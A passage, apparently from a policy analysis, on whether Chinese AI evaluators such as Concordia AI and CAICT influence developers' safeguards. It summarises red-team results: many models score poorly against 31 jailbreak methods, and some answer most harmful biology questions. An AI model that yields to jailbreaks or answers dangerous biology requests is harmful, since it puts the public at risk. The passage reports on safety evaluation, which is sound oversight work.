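The companies had already released those models when Concordia AI published its first report, so the platform did not cause the falling scores. CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab had published some results earlier and could have influenced the companies, but no evidence connects the improvements to either of them. The companies may also have improved their safeguards to satisfy customers or meet content rules, and this may have helped the models handle dangerous requests more safely.

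Safeguards remained weak at many developers. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of resistance to 31 jailbreak methods, and only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families did so consistently. On one test of harmful biology questions, 35% of the models refused fewer than a fifth of the questions. Several Chinese companies had reason to act on these results, but none is publicly known to have changed a model or delayed a release in response.

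Concordia AI has no ministry backing, so ignoring it carries less political risk for a company than ignoring CAICT. But Concordia AI publishes comparisons of named model families with foreign rivals, while CAICT usually leaves out the names. A company that cares about its reputation with foreign customers might therefore take a bad result from Concordia AI more seriously than one from CAICT.

The comparison is imperfect because Concordia AI has ties to the state institutes. It wrote a risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab and has joined the standards group that the lab's director chairs. It also promotes work on frontier risk, so it has an interest in showing that the dangers are growing and that its monitoring is useful.

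Researchers could still use repeated scores for named models to infer which evaluators companies listen to. Suppose Concordia AI reported that a Tencent model gave dangerous answers about biology, while CAICT told Tencent privately that the same model wrote malware too readily. An improvement only on biology in the next version would suggest that Tencent had responded to Concordia AI, while an improvement only on malware would suggest that it had responded to CAICT. Researchers would need to know what CAICT had told Tencent to make this comparison.
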